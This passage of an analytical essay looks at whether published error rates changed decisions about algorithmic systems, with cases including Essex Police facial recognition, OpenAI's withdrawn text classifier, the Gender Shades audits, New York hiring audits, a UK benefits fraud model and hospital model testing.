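The force commissioned independent tests, and in February 2025 University of Cambridge researchers had 188 actors walk past police cameras in Chelmsford. At the threshold of 55, the system identified 50.7% of people on the watchlist, according to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause*. For every 100 Black and 100 white people on the list, it would identify about ten more of the Black people, so the disadvantage fell on Black people whom police were looking for.

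Wilding and Booth, in *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias*, reported that false alerts were very rare, but that four of the six people wrongly identified were Black, compared with one in four of the actors. If every actor had been equally at risk, four or more of the six would have been Black about 4% of the time. Six cases are too few to settle whether Black actors were at greater risk. Even so, the force's equality assessment summarises the study as finding no disparity in incorrect identifications, omitting a warning its readers needed.

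Essex Police paused its deployments on 26 August 2025 and gave two reasons in its equality assessment. One part cites three false alerts in nine days, one of which came from a watchlist image of only 1.9 kilobytes. Another cites the Cambridge findings, which is also the reason the force gave journalists. Biometric Update's *Essex Police resume Corsight AI LFR with 57 arrests, no false matches* later attributed the pause to an audit by the data protection regulator, the ICO, but the ICO says the force had paused before the audit began. The Cambridge study probably contributed to the decision, but the false alerts might have been enough without it.

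The National Physical Laboratory ran the second test, and the force received its report three months after the Cambridge one. The laboratory reused video of 401 volunteers from police deployments in 2022. Its *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) reports that the software identified 89% of people on the watchlist at a threshold of 55. The rate was 94% for Black men and 86% for white men, and the differences between groups were not statistically significant. At a threshold of 50, with a watchlist of 18,000, the laboratory no longer considered the software equitable because false alerts differed significantly between groups.

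The two studies found similar gaps, ten points in the first and eight in the second, but a police spokesperson described the first as showing potential bias and the second as showing no statistically relevant bias. The laboratory's test included only 51 Black men and 86 white men, who each walked past the cameras about ten times. In the extreme case where all of a person's walks gave the same result, the 95% interval for the gap would run from −2 to 18 points. The second test therefore did not rule out the disparity that Cambridge had found.

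The overall identification rates, 89% of wanted people in one test and 51% in another, are much harder to reconcile. The system's performance may depend heavily on cameras, crowds and weather. In the laboratory's own test, the rate varied from 84% to 93% between locations and dates. In November 2025, the county's data ethics committee sensibly told the force not to ignore either study and suggested bringing both teams together to explain the difference (ecda, *Data Ethics Committee minutes*, 2025).

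Essex Police resumed using live facial recognition in April 2026 at the same threshold. It had introduced minimum face sizes for both watchlist and live images, and planned quarterly reviews of alerts and outcomes by age, gender and ethnicity. Corsight also updated the software and said it had reduced the disparity. Essex Police's *Live Facial Recognition* (2026) repeats this claim but gives no identification rates from before and after the update. The force says its earlier deployments showed no disparity in alerts, interventions or arrests. Those outcomes cannot show whether the system missed wanted people from some groups more often, because nobody knows how many from each group walked past undetected.

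Corsight reported that in the first 22 deployments after the pause, the system scanned 353,000 faces and produced 173 alerts, 143 interventions and 57 arrests, with no false positives. The absence of reported false alerts is encouraging, but Corsight's announcement gives no account of how anyone confirmed that the 30 alerts without an intervention were correct. The Cambridge study probably helped bring about the pause of over seven months and closer monitoring, but the published figures do not show whether the gap in correct identifications, the force's stated reason for pausing, has closed.

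### OpenAI's text classifier

OpenAI released a free detector of AI-written text in January 2023. Its announcement, *New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text*, reported that on a difficult set of English texts, the tool labelled 26% of AI-written texts and 9% of human-written texts as likely AI-written. At those rates, if a teacher had used it on 1,000 essays, 100 of them AI-written, it would have flagged 26 AI-written essays and 81 human-written ones, so about three in four flags would have been wrong. OpenAI warned against using the tool as the main basis for a decision.

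On 20 July 2023 OpenAI withdrew its AI text classifier, citing its "low rate of accuracy". The company had published that low rate when it released the tool in January, so the figures alone cannot explain why it acted in July. By then, teachers had tried the tool, journalists had written about its mistakes, and newer language models had appeared. The tool was free, so OpenAI lost little by removing it.

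Publishing the error rates may still have made the withdrawal easier to justify and discouraged some teachers from relying on the tool. However, nobody counted the students whom teachers accused before the withdrawal. The case also shows the risk of relying on disclosure alone, since a developer can be open about a classifier's flaws and still release it when it is unfit for its most obvious use.

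### Face classifiers after Gender Shades

*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) provides the best evidence that publishing error rates changes products. It followed *Gender Shades*, for which Buolamwini and Gebru tested gender classifiers from Microsoft, IBM and Face++. Error rates were at most 0.8% for lighter-skinned men but reached 34.7% for darker-skinned women. Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 and added two companies that the first study had not tested or named.

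| Company | Named in Gender Shades | Error rate for darker-skinned women, 2017 | Same group, 2018 | All faces, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% | 1.6% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% | 4.4% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% | 6.6% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% | 8.7% |

All three companies named in the audit released new versions, which improved most for darker-skinned women. In 2018, Amazon and Kairos, which the audit had not named, still had error rates close to those of the named companies a year earlier. This makes it less likely that the whole industry was improving at the same pace regardless of the audit.

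Nobody measured Amazon and Kairos in 2017, so they could have improved just as much from a worse start. The named companies could also have begun work on new versions before the audit, and five companies is a very small sample. Still, the size and timing of the improvements make it hard to believe that the audit had no effect.

It is less certain how far the improvement extended beyond the test. The companies knew which test they had done poorly on, and Raji and Buolamwini used the same photographs again, so a developer could have tuned its software to similar portraits of politicians. Some people also objected to any software that assigns a gender to strangers, and a lower error rate could not resolve that objection.

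The audit gave the companies a clear reason to act because it named them, compared them with their competitors on the same test and identified a fault that more varied training data could reduce. The companies could also retrain their own models, whereas a hospital that finds a weakness in a sepsis model can usually only ask its supplier for a fix.

### New York's hiring audits

Since July 2023, New York City has barred employers from using automated hiring tools without a bias audit and a published summary of the results. The audit's main measure is the impact ratio, a group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group. If a tool passes 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. The law sets no minimum ratio, and the ratio doesn't measure how many qualified applicants the tool rejected from either group.

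*Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) had 155 student investigators check the websites of 391 employers as a job seeker might. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices telling applicants about a tool, so at most 5% of the employers had published an audit that an applicant could find.

The other 95% did not necessarily break the law. It covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do. Some of the 373 employers without a report may not have used such a tool. Outsiders cannot distinguish these employers from those that ignored the law, and the title of Wright and colleagues' paper refers to this problem. Fear of discrimination claims may also keep some employers from publishing a report.

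Enforcement has been weak. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city department that enforces the law. The department had received only two complaints in two years. It had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases at the same companies.

Under the law, applicants saw very few figures and could do little with the ones they saw. A job seeker who reads that a tool has an impact ratio of 0.75 can decline to apply, but usually cannot choose a different screening process for the same job. The results might have been different if the city had collected every audit in one public database and investigated low ratios itself.

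### The Universal Credit advances model

In Britain, the Department for Work and Pensions uses machine learning to flag possible fraud in applications for advances on Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit. In February 2024 its own fairness analysis found a "statistically significant outcome disparity" between groups defined by age, disability, marital status and nationality. The analysis did not cover race or sex, among other characteristics. The department concluded that it remained "reasonable and proportionate" to keep using the model, as Booth (2024) reported in the Guardian's *Revealed: bias found in AI system used to detect UK benefits fraud*.

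The department mainly argued that a member of staff always makes the final decision on a claim. This reduces the risk that the model alone will deny someone money, but it does not help a person whose payment is late because of an unnecessary check. Advances are for people who cannot wait for their first payment, so even a short delay can be serious.

The British department's decision might still be right. The disparity could be statistically significant but tiny, and a slightly uneven model could treat people better than random checks or the judgement of busy staff. Almost no one outside the department can assess this, because the department released the analysis only after a freedom of information request and blacked out the details of which groups fared worse. Amsterdam's critics, by contrast, could use the city's figures to dispute both the model and the decision to drop it.

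### How many hospitals test their models

Surveys of American hospitals give some idea of how often organisations look for errors. Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues (2025), in *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals*, analysed responses from 2,425 hospitals to a 2023 survey. About 65% used predictive models. Of those, 61% had tested models for accuracy on their own data and 44% had tested them for bias.

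Hospitals were more likely to test their models if they developed them themselves, had high operating margins or belonged to a larger health system. Most hospitals with models got them from the company that supplied their medical records software. Poorer independent hospitals are therefore the most likely to depend on a supplier's figures and the least able to check whether they hold for their own patients.

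A federal analysis of the next year's survey, *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI* (2025), reported higher shares, about four in five for accuracy and three in four for bias. The two analyses may have counted evaluation differently, so the true increase could be smaller. Both rely on hospitals' own descriptions, and a hospital could answer yes after comparing a few dozen alerts with patient records. Neither survey shows how many hospitals rejected a model or changed its threshold because of a test.

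### What separates the cases

The table compares the cases on five features that might explain the decisions.

| Case and outcome | When the figures arrived | Tester | Publicity | Legal duty | Alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smart Check: dropped | During a pilot | The city | Journalists already had access | Ban on discrimination | Existing caseworkers |
| Essex Police: paused, then resumed | A year into use | Outside researchers | Little until after the pause | Duty to consider equality | Ordinary policing |
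| OpenAI's detector: withdrawn | At release | OpenAI | Published by OpenAI | None specific to detectors | No tool, at little cost |
| Named face classifiers: improved | After release | Outside researchers | Wide, by company name | None specific to accuracy | Retraining |
| New York hiring tools: little visible change | Yearly | Outside auditors | Employers' own websites | Duty to audit and publish | Screening by staff |
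| Universal Credit advances: kept | During use | The department | After the decision, with details removed | Duty to consider equality | Other checks on claims |

Whether the tester was independent does not explain which cases succeeded and which failed. An outside tester makes the figures more believable but cannot make anyone act on them. Amsterdam and the British benefits department each tested their own models, but only Amsterdam stopped. New York requires independent auditors, with little visible effect.

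A legal duty to consider equality is not enough to bring about a change, since the same British duty applied to both Essex Police and the benefits department, but some regulators can order one. Rite Aid, an American pharmacy chain, used face recognition to look for suspected shoplifters from 2012 to 2020. Federal regulators later banned it from using the technology in its stores for five years, noting higher false positive rates in shops that served mainly Black and Asian communities, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*. By then, staff had confronted customers over false matches and, in one case, searched an 11-year-old girl.

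Publicity seems to matter more, particularly when it names a company beside its competitors. The expectation of publicity may also affect decisions. Essex Police paused deployment more than six months before the public learned of the Cambridge results, but the force had been criticized that May for its earlier equality assessment and could expect more criticism.

How much each organisation stood to lose by acting on the error rates seems to explain the decisions best. Amsterdam still had its caseworkers, OpenAI gave up a free tool, and the face-software companies could keep selling an improved product. Essex Police could stop for a few months without giving up the technology. But when British police chiefs raised the threshold for searches of custody photographs, forces complained about lost leads and the chiefs soon reversed the change. If potential loss is the main factor, error rates will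 influence decisions most before an organisation has signed a long contract or dismissed the staff who used to do the work. This is only a reasonable guess, because the six cases were hand-picked and their features overlap.

### Decisions that leave no record

People hear about these decisions because something newsworthy happened. A hospital that decides not to buy a classifier because of the miss rate on its model card does not announce the decision, and a developer that fixes a fault before release may never mention it. Many organisations must also have seen poor figures and carried on without any journalist asking about the figures.

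News coverage alone doesn't show how often organisations reject a model after receiving worrying error rates. Suppose 1,000 organisations receive such rates and ten of their decisions reach the news. Eight of those ten stopped using the model and two kept it. If 300 of the other 990 also rejected the model, the overall rejection rate is 31%. If none of them did, it is 0.8%. The news coverage would be the same in both cases.

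Famous cases could exaggerate the influence of error rates on deployment decisions, because a cancelled project is more newsworthy than one that continues. They could also understate it if most of the influence comes through purchases that never happen, so the direction of the error is unknown. Hospital surveys avoid part of this problem because every hospital gets the same question, whether or not it made the news.

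Researchers could get much closer to an answer by asking about decisions as well as tests. In the hospital survey, they could ask how many models each hospital considered in the past year, how many it rejected, and whether an error rate was the main reason. Public bodies could record the same information when they buy software, including the products they turned down. Algorithm registers could keep entries for abandoned systems, with the results that led to each one being abandoned. Amsterdam already has the figures to do this for Smart Check.
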